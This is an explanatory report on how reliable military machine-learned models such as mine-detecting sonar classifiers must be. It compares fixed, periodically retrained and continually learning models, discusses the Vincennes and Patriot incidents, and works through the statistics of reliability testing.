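# Reliability requirements for military AI and the choice between fixed and continually learning models

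## What are fixed and continually learning models, and where do armed forces use them?

Armed forces use machine-learned models, computer programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, for work ranging from paperwork to finding mines and identifying submarines. Before such a model enters service, somebody tests and approves it. Some models then stay exactly as approved, engineers replace others at intervals with newly trained versions, and a few experimental ones keep changing while they work. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls a model that has stopped changing "Learned AI" and one that goes on changing in operation "Learning AI", as reported in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). The distinction matters because testers evaluate one version of a model, and a model that has changed since then is, strictly, a different one.

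### Training, testing and deployment

One example is a sonar model that detects mines. An underwater vehicle runs above the seabed with a side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to either side and builds a picture from the echoes. A mine tends to appear as a bright spot with a dark acoustic shadow behind it, but so do many boulders and oil drums. People take a long time to go through these pictures after each mission. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, a Navy speaker named shorter post-mission analysis as one of the gains from AI in mine warfare.

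Nobody has a reliable set of written rules for telling a mine from a boulder. With machine learning, as the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains, developers let the model arrive at a procedure from a large number of examples, with correction for wrong outputs. For the sonar model, an example is a small patch of the sonar picture plus a label, "mine" or "not a mine", from an analyst who knows what lay there. The patch enters as a grid of brightness values. The model multiplies these by its weights, adds up the results, repeats this through several layers and ends with a score, say 0.3. If the label is "mine", the score should have been close to 1. The training program then works out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that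 shrinks the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error for that weight

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. After many passes over many patches, the weights stop changing much. Image models can have hundreds of millions of weights, and a single weight generally has no plain meaning, so people have to test the model, rather than read its weights, to find out whether it will mistake a lobster pot for a mine.

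They have to test the model on fresh data, since it can do very well on its training patches by fitting their accidental details. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, distinguishes four data sets. Developers use the training set to set the weights and the validation set to tune the training process. Developers and testers share a test set for checking the finished model. The independent test set shares no examples with the other three, and testers keep it from the developers. It also has to include examples unlike the training data, to test how the model performs on them.

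Suppose the independent set for the sonar model contains 100 mines, and the model flags 90 of them along with 210 harmless objects. Its recall, the share of real mines it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real mines, is 90 out of 300, or 30%. With a lower score threshold for alarms, the model would find more mines but also flag more harmless objects.

To deploy the approved model, technicians copy its weights to the vehicle's computer, where the model gives each patch a score. Scoring doesn't change the weights. The model keeps learning only if someone leaves the correction step running on board or runs it again ashore.

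The reason to want continual learning is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. A mine-detection model may train on images of sandy seabeds and then be used over a rocky one. The Navy may fit a new sonar, or an enemy may lay a mine with a new shape. When the difference grows over time, engineers call it drift. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a Navy aviation laboratory, describes the deployed environment as "necessarily different" from the training one. That seems right, because a training set is a sample from the past. Better samples help with known targets but do little about a mine that nobody has imaged yet. In an experiment called ROCX, researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory designed the data collection around the target materials, their surroundings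 and the sensors, according to Naval Aviation News (2026).

Four more terms describe how systems are checked. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, for example 90% recall on listed mine types over sand. Validation checks whether it serves its intended use, such as helping a crew to clear a channel in time. A system can pass verification and fail validation. (The "validation set" above is mostly unrelated to this sense of the word.) Engineers and programme managers use developmental testing during design, often on single components, to learn what works and what carries risk. In operational testing, typical users run the whole system under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

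### Four arrangements after approval

The simplest arrangement is a fixed model, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls "frozen". The sonar model goes to sea with the weights that the testers approved, and a year later it still gives the same patch the same score. All the test evidence still applies to the model, though conditions at sea may no longer match those in the tests. A navy can gain some flexibility from fixed models by keeping several. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, a Navy official named Haase asks for a "fleet of models" for automatic target recognition, the software that detects and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data, with registries to track which model suits which environment. Crews would then switch between models for sand and models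 for rock without altering either, though they could still pick the wrong one.

With periodic retraining, the weights change only between approved versions. After the vehicle returns, analysts label the new contacts, and engineers train a new version on both old and new data. They then run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything got worse. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one. If it then performs poorly at sea, the crew can return to the previous version, which is called rollback. How long the cycle takes depends mostly on labelling and testing. Project AMMO, the US Navy's programme for mine-detection models, aims to teach underwater drones to recognise new mine types in days, according to Al-Monitor's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026).

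The third arrangement keeps the weights fixed and changes what the model receives alongside the sensor data. It is most familiar from language models, which respond to a prompt, a piece of text that can hold instructions, documents or notes from earlier work. An ordinary sonar classifier accepts only image patches, but a mine-hunting system could use this arrangement if its model also accepted text, or if it compared each contact with a stored library of reference pictures. An operator might then write that regular rows of round echoes in this bay are fish traps, and the note would accompany every later patch. Deleting the note restores the old behaviour at once, which is an advantage over retraining. However, even with fixed weights, the same patch can get a different answer when the notes change, and a wrong note can spoil every later judgement. Testing the model without notes therefore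 covers only part of what the crew will use.

Continual learning in service changes the weights themselves, repeatedly, while the model works. Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning*, a review of 81 methods, describe the data as a stream of batches:

D(t,b) = {X(t,b), Y(t,b)}

X stands for the inputs and Y for their labels in batch b of task t. For the sonar model, a task might be one stretch of coast and a batch might be one hour of contacts. The model has to fit each batch with little or no access to older data and still perform on the earlier tasks. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Learning is "online" when it happens in real time.

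At sea, no analyst rides in the vehicle to label new inputs. Goodman and colleagues explain that the software can instead group similar inputs and treat each group as a new class or as more examples of an old one. If it groups an unfamiliar mine with boulders, the next update makes that mistake more likely. Separate updates also make the models harder to track. If ten vehicles leave port with the same approved model and learn in ten different bays, they return with ten different models, and nobody has tested any of them.

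In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense calls this arrangement "dynamic learning", describes its challenges as "not yet widespread", and notes that test results give only a snapshot of such a system. It adds that such a system may have an advantage over static ones, whose responses an enemy can learn to predict. Seven months earlier, the department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems had declared that fixed test configurations "are a thing of the past". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one rests on plans for continuous retraining as well as additional learning. Retraining alone is enough to give testers a new version every few weeks or days, even if no weapon or vehicle yet updates its own weights during operations.

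### Present uses, by the cost of an error

Errors in office work do relatively little harm. A language model that summarises a regulation badly wastes a reader's time, but the reader can usually check the original. Such assistants mostly follow the third arrangement, with fixed weights and a changing supply of documents. Formal test guidance barely covers them. The Department of Defense excludes generative AI from its operational-test manual until test procedures mature, and leaves business systems out of the autonomy guidebook.

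In maintenance, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection, while a missed crack can have much worse consequences, usually later. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) reports that engineers at the Navy's Panama City warfare centre have fitted an uncrewed underwater vehicle with high-resolution sonar and cameras, and pass the data to a learned model that detects physical damage on submerged objects. A fixed model would be enough for the job as NAVSEA describes it, since the model only has to turn sensor data into inspection results.

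The harm from a mistake in intelligence analysis depends on what people do because of it. *LM Revolutionizes Maritime Surveillance with AI-Powered Tech* (ASDNews, 2025) describes Lockheed Martin's flight tests of a radar that recognises maritime targets. When the software detected a target, it redirected the radar in real time, so one false detection could pull the sensor away from a real ship. A fixed model can redirect a radar in this way, so the system may adapt without learning. The company planned to use the recorded flight data afterwards to develop other systems, which suggests that training happens on the ground.

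In December 2025 the shipbuilder HII delivered and sea-tested two Watcher boats, small uncrewed vessels for the US Marine Corps. According to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the project, the boat can cross hundreds of miles of contested water by itself, loiter, and then sprint to intercept a fleeing vessel (Seapower Magazine, *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy*, 2026). HII advertises AI for recognising contacts and making decisions on board, but does not state whether any of it learns in service. In a September 2026 Navy exercise, operators wrote a mission plan, sent it to an uncrewed aircraft and watched the aircraft carry it out (Ceder, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, 2026). Operators can give an aircraft new behaviour this way without changing a model's weights.

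When target recognition is used to find mines, a missed mine is far more serious than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes some hours of work by divers or vehicles, while a missed mine can destroy a ship and kill part of its crew. Companies are moving this recognition work onto the vehicles. Bedrock Ocean Exploration announced in November 2026 that its underwater fleet now classifies seafloor contacts on board, with people reviewing the results in real time (Seapower Magazine, *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review*, 2026). A reviewer can catch false alarms, but review helps less with a mine that the model never flags, unless the reviewer also looks at the rest of the image.

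In July 2026, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii, two Navy MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating underwater microphones used to detect submarines, and fed the sound to SensorMAX, a Lockheed Martin classifier (Lockheed Martin, 2026). When a new sound turned up, operators labelled it, retrained the model on the ground and sent a small update to the helicopter in flight. Each retraining took under five minutes. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* adds that the updates apply to compact classifiers built on a larger model of sensor signals, so most of the weights probably stay fixed.

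SensorMAX falls between periodic retraining and continual learning. People choose the examples and supply the labels, as in ordinary retraining, but the model changes during the mission. The company lists four steps, "capture, label, retrain and deploy", with no test between the last two. The press release may leave out a quick automatic check, but five minutes would not allow much more. An engineer on the programme told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that initial identification went better than expected. Lockheed Martin's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates from before or after an update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraining helped or whether it made the model worse at recognising sounds it had learned earlier.

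Errors are most serious in weapons that select targets, because they may cause a death that nobody had a chance to prevent. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a supervising operator can override, but not every weapon on an uncrewed platform. In a demonstration that Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August, an uncrewed Saildrone vessel launched two missiles using data on a target that stood in for a fast attack boat. A remotely operated combat system provided the fire control. The company does not describe any model that chose the target or learned from the shots.

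## Why do military uses demand more reliability than most commercial ones?

Military AI often needs to be more reliable than commercial AI because its mistakes can sink a ship or kill an aircrew, and an enemy may be trying to cause them. Most people use AI in products whose mistakes they can undo, such as a bad shopping recommendation or a misread invoice. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on Air Force testing, described defence systems as "more complex, consequential, and subject to more regulation than commercial systems". Its commercial examples ranged from chatbots and recommendation engines to self-driving cars, which can also kill people, so the claim holds for only some comparisons.

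### Twenty mines among 10,000 contacts

The acceptable error rate depends on whether the harm can be reversed. When people can easily correct a product's errors, they can tolerate many of them and judge the product by its average performance. The average is a poor guide when one error can destroy a ship. *Pentagon assures safe passage through Strait of Hormuz despite presence of mines* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon guaranteed ships safe passage through the strait shortly after a US naval command had warned them about mines there. Such a guarantee includes a promise that any mines the searchers missed will not harm the ships.

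Suppose a survey of a shipping channel produces 10,000 sonar contacts, of which 20 are mines. The model detects 95% of mines and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless objects. (These are made-up figures, chosen to show the arithmetic.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless objects | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |

Of roughly 219 alarms, 19 are real, which is under 9%. The general formula for precision shows why:

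precision = (m × r) ÷ (m × r + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of contacts that are mines (0.002), r is recall (0.95) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.02). Because harmless objects outnumber mines by about 500 to 1, even a small f can produce far more false alarms than real detections. For half of its alarms to be real, the model would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, a tenth of its current rate.

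Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. The model classifies 98% of contacts correctly, but a model that never raised an alarm would score 99.8% while missing every mine.

Divers or vehicles then have to inspect all 219 objects. At half an hour each, that takes about 110 hours, and the Navy may need the work done quickly. When it sought help against Iranian mines in 2026, the AI firm Domino's pitch centered on speed, as Mike Stone of Reuters reported in Defense News. Clearing the Strait of Hormuz still took divers as well as underwater drones, according to Stephen N R (2026) in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*.

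A model that detects 95% of mines will miss one in 20 on average. That missed mine, more than the time lost to false alarms, is the reason to demand higher reliability. If the model's chance of detecting each mine is independent of the others, its chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, it would need to detect about 99.7% of mines. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that misses one half-buried mine will probably miss the next one like it. Clustering makes a perfect search somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests, and a very bad search much more likely.

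A shop's product recommender with the same rates might choose from 10,000 products, 20 of which a certain customer would buy. It would show her 219 products, and she would buy 19. The shop would lose one sale but would probably be very pleased with the other 19, because the 200 unwanted suggestions would take her only a few seconds to scroll past.

### An opponent, thin data and poor feedback

An enemy might deliberately try to fool a military model, for example by arranging boulders to confuse a sonar. Testers usually measure how often a model errs on a sample of cases, while an enemy looks for the cases where it errs most. Suppose a model finds 95% of mines overall but only 40% of those with one unusual casing, which were rare in the test set. An enemy who learns this will lay mines with that casing, and the model's detection rate will fall to 40% even though its weights haven't changed.

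In his dissertation, *War Machine Learning*, former naval officer Vasankari (2026) contrasts military data with medical data, which patients and hospitals generally want to be right. He describes an electronic-warfare trick in which jamming aircraft slowly raise the background noise. The defending radars' detection thresholds rise with it, so attackers can come closer before they are detected. An opponent can also use different camouflage in peacetime, or behave oddly during exercises, so that the other side collects misleading examples. It can also tamper with the training data itself, which is called data poisoning. Commercial systems face opponents too, such as fraudsters who constantly probe a bank's card-checking model, but the bank soon hears from angry customers and can usually refund them.

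Vasankari describes military data as both abundant and scarce. Sensors produce a great deal of it, but many systems have no internet connection, and secrecy rules keep data in separate stores. This separation is partly deliberate, because it limits what a spy who gets into one store can see. Much of the remaining data is lost after use. An operator may work out what a contact was but have nowhere in the system to record the answer, so only the image or only the label survives. The head of Anduril, a maker of military drones, complained in 2024 that huge quantities of defence data were "currently evaporating". He sells systems that would use such data, but Vasankari's study of sonar images also points to a data problem, since poor sensor data caused the model to fail. Scarcity leaves developers with fewer examples to train on and testers with fewer to show that a rare error really is rare.

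A commercial operator can often choose where its product works. A robotaxi company, for example, can start with one sunny city and map every street, but a navy has to look for mines where the enemy put them, perhaps in mud its vehicles have never surveyed. The National Academies committee called such distribution shift "a certainty". Commercial models face it as well, but a company can pause its service while it investigates, which is hard to do during a battle.

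Pausing or repairing a model also requires a working link to it. Commercial tools for monitoring and updating models are mostly designed for a constant, fast connection, which the committee expected most Air Force operations to lack. The problem is worse at sea because radio barely penetrates seawater. A submerged vehicle has to surface or use a slow acoustic link, so nobody ashore can check its doubtful contacts as they come up. Lockheed Martin did send a model update to a helicopter in flight during the RIMPAC exercise, so some naval links are good enough, at least when no enemy is trying to disrupt them.

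Military users can also get less feedback about their models' mistakes. According to the committee, some self-driving systems record data whenever the driver and the AI disagree, which gives engineers a steady supply of likely mistakes. In the mine search, divers inspect the 219 alarms and find out which were false, but nobody inspects the other 9,781 contacts, which include the missed mine. Ships passing safely is weak evidence that no mine was missed, since some mines count several ships before they explode. The navy can therefore measure its model's precision from ordinary work, but not its recall. To measure recall, it has to lay dummy mines in known positions or search the same seabed again by a better method.

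A continually learning model that updated itself from the divers' reports would get many examples of harmless objects but none of the mines it had missed. It could become better at avoiding false alarms while getting worse at finding mines, and the daily figures would show only the improvement.

### Vincennes, Patriot and the drone boats

The best-documented failures of military automation come from older systems that followed programmed rules. Neither the USS Vincennes shootdown of 1988 nor the Patriot losses of 2003 involved a learned model, as far as the official accounts show. These cases are still useful because most of what went wrong was outside the software, in conditions that a learned model would also face.

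On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military jets. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles. About 290 people were aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) established that the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly throughout.

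The crew made two errors about the airliner. Warships query aircraft by radio using a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his console but left the IFF equipment receiving replies from the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He received a code, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. Another sailor later reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people under stress who are sure of a story may reject data that contradicts it.

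The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His large displays could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on what people told him. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. The head of Central Command thought that the last report "may have been pivotal", while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that it would have been decisive. The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired had he used only the Aegis data.

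That finding is a reason to doubt that a human check can make up for an unreliable model, since the machine was right and the people overrode it without noticing. The investigators also found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean. The Gulf had over a thousand commercial flights a week, and crews there had little time to react. Using the tools in conditions so different from those they were designed for was a kind of distribution shift.

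The Patriot cases show the opposite mistake, too much trust in the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, a US Army missile defense system, fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, described an operating procedure that was "largely automatic", with crews trained to trust the software. That procedure suits a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

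The mine-search arithmetic applies here too. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but nearly a fifth of the targets were friendly if the targets are taken to be the nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft. The comparison is rough, since some flights passed many batteries and others passed none. The board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could kill someone.

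One of the two aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March 2003. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The investigators thought the criteria should have been based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's descent matched the criteria, its IFF transponder did not answer, and the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm.

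Poor communications made the situation worse. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Given enough examples of real Iraqi missiles, a learned classifier might have mistaken fewer other objects for them, but the transponder would still have been silent, the communications equipment would still have been missing, and the crew would still have had only one minute to decide.

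The board recommended more operator control, with new displays, software and training to support it. After Vincennes, more control alone looks like a weak remedy, because operators need time and independent information as well as the authority to say no. In his preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Paul Scharre recommended drawing on past experience with automation as the Pentagon brings in more autonomous systems. Operators' need for all three is probably the most useful lesson from that experience.

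The drone-boat accidents of 2025 are closer to modern AI but less well documented. During a Navy test off California in July, one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another struck its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described it as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. Weeks earlier, another uncrewed vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and rescuers recovered him.

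An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Nobody has said publicly whether a learned model was at fault. Testing a model by itself would miss this kind of communication problem, since two programs can each pass their tests and still fail to communicate correctly. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. In July 2026 the Navy still used the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, the same type as one of the boats in the collision, in its first live-fire exercise, according to Barrett (2026), in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*.

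### Answering for the use of force

Companies answer for faulty products, usually to customers, regulators and courts. Armed forces use violence on purpose, and the law of war requires the people who plan and order attacks to distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander using an AI system can't meet those duties without knowing, before an attack, what the system tends to get wrong. If the attack goes wrong, investigators need to find out what the system detected and displayed.

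The Vincennes inquiry could reconstruct what happened because Aegis had recorded the altitude, speed and IFF data along with the operators' button presses. Without those recordings, the investigators would have had only the accounts of several sailors who sincerely misremembered the aircraft as descending. If a similar incident involved a fixed model, investigators could run the recorded inputs through the same weights and see the same output. If the model had kept learning, they would also need a copy of its weights from the moment of firing and the data behind its recent updates. Engineers can build a system to save both, but it has to work on a small vehicle that may not come back.

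Accountability has been less severe than the principle suggests. The Vincennes investigators recommended no discipline. The head of Central Command sent the captain's air-warfare adviser a mild letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence in the Tornado loss and concluded that the crew that shot it down had fired within its rules of engagement. Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification. The British board agreed that the transponder had a fault but listed seven other contributory factors.

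A more recent inquiry was harsher. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. It also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's data link had been failing for days. The sailors on watch also did not know that the ship's IFF system was not working. Investigators still judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him about a month after the shootdown. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships and spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

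Nothing in that account suggests that the equipment used a learned model. But a captain who has to answer for a shot despite faulty equipment has good reason to ask what the equipment does when it fails and whether it alerts the crew, because a silent failure is worse for him than a frequent one that everybody knows about.

### Cheap drones, airliners and office software

One objection is that armed forces have always accepted losses, and that some weapons are meant to be lost. Reuters put the price of Ukraine's sea drones, which are mostly remote-controlled, at close to $250,000 each. If each boat has a 70% chance of reaching its target, and one hit is enough, four boats have a 99% chance of success (1 − 0.3⁴) for about a million dollars. An airline could not operate with a 30% failure rate, but for this job it makes little sense to spend years perfecting a single boat.

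The objection is right about mission failure, with two qualifications. The American boats are more ambitious designs and cost up to a few million dollars each, so four of them are less expendable. The 99% figure also holds only if failures are independent, and four boats with the same software may all stop for the same reason or be fooled by the same decoy.

It also covers only one kind of failure. A cheap drone that sinks on the way is a small financial loss, but the same drone could kill civilians by attacking a ferry. An uncrewed vessel with no target at all endangered the captain of the capsized support boat. A sensible requirement for an expendable drone can therefore allow frequent failures to arrive while strictly limiting harm to the wrong people. It may make sense to focus testing on the software that selects targets and stops the engine, and to accept more navigation failures.

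Much military software has no such dangerous part. A program that drafts leave forms or sorts supply requests has about the same stakes in a naval office as in an insurance company, though the naval version may need better protection for secret data. The National Academies committee groups logistics software and recommender systems with Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, because all three combine AI components to solve a well-defined problem. Systems grouped this way can still differ greatly in how much harm an error would cause. The stakes of office software rise when its output informs a decision about force, for example if a summariser drops the word "school" from a report on a possible target.

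The reliability a model needs also depends on what it replaces. The National Academies committee expected users to compare AI with what they had before, and said the right amount of testing depends on urgency as well as risk. If tired analysts find 85% of mines, a model that finds 95% may be worth using, provided it does not miss the ones they would have caught. This comparison lowers the reliability needed to use the model alongside the analysts, but it does much less to justify declaring a channel clear.

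Civilian practice is sometimes as strict as military practice or stricter, and civilian standards are not always settled. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that US accident investigators called for new rules after a civilian government research drone collided with a pleasure boat. They found that the drone had been hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring. Higher stakes also do not guarantee better testing. In 2023 the National Academies committee found industry ahead of the Air Force in testing AI at scale, and the Pentagon had not yet published department-wide guidance on it. The manuals and guidebooks of 2024 and 2025 have filled part of that gap.

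Mine clearance, air-defence identification and target selection need more reliability than recommenders, chatbots and ordinary office tools, whoever uses them. It is much less clear that they need more than airliners or medical devices, where errors also kill and regulators already demand a great deal. But militaries have more trouble getting evidence that their systems are reliable. Airlines fly the same routes every day and can study the faults that crews report, while a navy rarely clears a live minefield and can't learn from the enemy how many mines remain.

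## How much testing does it take to show that a model is reliable?

Testers can work out in advance how many trials they need to support a claim about reliability. A trial is one occasion on which the model could fail, such as one mine passing through the sonar's view. Suppose a navy wants evidence that its model misses fewer than one mine in 1,000. This is a little stricter than the 99.7% detection rate needed in the search for 20 mines.

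### Counting trials without a failure

Call the highest acceptable failure probability p, so here p is 0.001. A model that fails with exactly that probability will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, and a worse model will do so less often. Testers therefore choose n large enough that an unacceptable model would rarely get through. If "rarely" means with probability a, the condition is:

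(1 − p)^n ≤ a

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(a) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a is 5%, the usual choice, testers need 2,995 failure-free trials for p = 0.001 and 29,956 for p = 0.0001. Dividing 3 by p gives a good approximation. Statisticians call 1 − a the confidence level, here 95%. It describes the test procedure, because a model that misses at least one mine in 1,000 would pass the 2,995-trial test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular model is good, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

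The protection software of Sizewell B, a civilian nuclear reactor, was required to have a failure probability of 0.001 each time the reactor needs it, according to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because they need sophisticated technology to protect against an enemy, even though simpler designs protect better against a system's own faults.

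Even good models often fail such a test. A model that misses one mine in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss. A model that misses one in 10,000 still fails about a quarter of the time.

Testers can allow for a failure by planning a longer test. With one failure permitted, they add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

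(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ a

For p = 0.001, a test that permits one failure takes 4,742 trials, 58% more than the 2,995 needed when none is permitted. Permitting two failures takes about 6,300. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study of driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock, gives the formula for any number of failures. Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures beforehand. If they run 2,995 trials, see one failure and only then decide to continue to 4,742, an unacceptable model has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing can reach 7.6% instead of 5%.

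### Similar pictures, new seabeds and a clever enemy

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions in which crews will use the model, and that the model stays the same throughout.

Independent trials are expensive at sea, so a navy might lay 60 dummy mines and image each one 50 times to get 3,000 pictures. But if the model tends to get either all or none of a mine's pictures right, the test amounts to about 60 trials, and 60 successes show only that the model misses fewer than about 5% of mines. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warned that in the worst case even slight correlations between failures can make a claim "dangerously optimistic" if assessors ignore them. Salako's method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation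 and see how much confidence they lose.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption about conditions. A model's overall failure rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs:

failure rate in use = (share of sand × failure rate on sand) + (share of rock × failure rate on rock)

Suppose the model misses 0.05% of mines on sand and 2% on rock. On a test set that is 98% sand and 2% rock, it misses about 0.09% overall, which is within the limit. Where the seabed is half sand and half rock, the unchanged model misses about 1%, ten times the limit.

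An enemy can deliberately change the mix of mines, for example by laying only those with an unusual casing that the model tends to miss. If that casing accounts for one in 10,000 of the mines the testers sample from, there is a 74% chance that 2,995 trials include none of them. The testers' calculation is still correct for the mix they sampled, but the enemy no longer lays that mix. More random trials from the old mix would help only slightly, so a navy also needs people who look for weak spots as an enemy would.

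### What an update does to old evidence

An update replaces the model that achieved the 2,995 successes. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the same problem for ordinary software, where engineers fix a fault and then continue testing. Most statistical models of this process assumed that every fix worked. In practice a fix can introduce a new fault, and for safety-critical software they called the possible increase in unreliability "unbounded". They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time without seeing a failure.

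It is harder to tell by inspection what a change to a learned model will affect. A programmer who changes ten lines of code can often trace which functions use them. A training step typically changes most of the weights a little, and the model uses the same weights to classify many kinds of patch, so an update meant to improve detection of mines in mud can change its answers about mines on sand. Most answers will probably stay the same, but a strict requirement allows few new errors. If the old version missed one mine in 2,000, an update that misses one more in every 1,000 puts the model over the limit.

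If test results from one version can't be counted toward the next, a model updated weekly needs 52 × 2,995 = 155,740 failure-free trials a year. If each trial involves sending a vehicle past an object on the seabed, and a crew can run 20 trials a day, testing one version takes about 150 days. A fixed model needs its 2,995 trials only once, although those results also become less useful as conditions at sea change from those in the test.

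Frequent updates also give bad models more chances to pass. Suppose developers submit a new version every week, each just bad enough to be unacceptable, and the navy fields the first one that passes. If each version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. To hold that chance to 5%, testers would have to require about 6,944 failure-free trials of each version.

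A model that learns during a mission doesn't have a single failure probability to measure. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli noted in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that when a conventional program's failure probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission. For a learning model, the probability would also depend on what the vehicle had seen so far.

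### Reusing the evidence

The figure of 155,740 trials is a worst case because it leaves out any evidence from earlier, similar versions. A regression test also takes little time once somebody has collected and labelled the sonar patches, because a classifier can process 2,995 stored patches quickly. The rerun is a complete test of the new version if the patches are independent, still resemble the conditions of use and have not influenced the model.

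Keeping the patches from influencing the model is difficult. Every time developers hear that one version passed and another failed, they learn something about the test set, and after many rounds they may have selected a version that happens to suit those patches. Stored inputs are a poor test of a model that steers the vehicle, since a new version would take a different path and receive different inputs. The archive also won't contain the new type of mine that made the update necessary.

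Testers can get more out of an archive by running the old and new versions side by side. When the model only answers "mine" or "not a mine", two versions that agree are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements can change the failure rate:

change in failure rate = (cases newly wrong − cases newly right) ÷ number of cases

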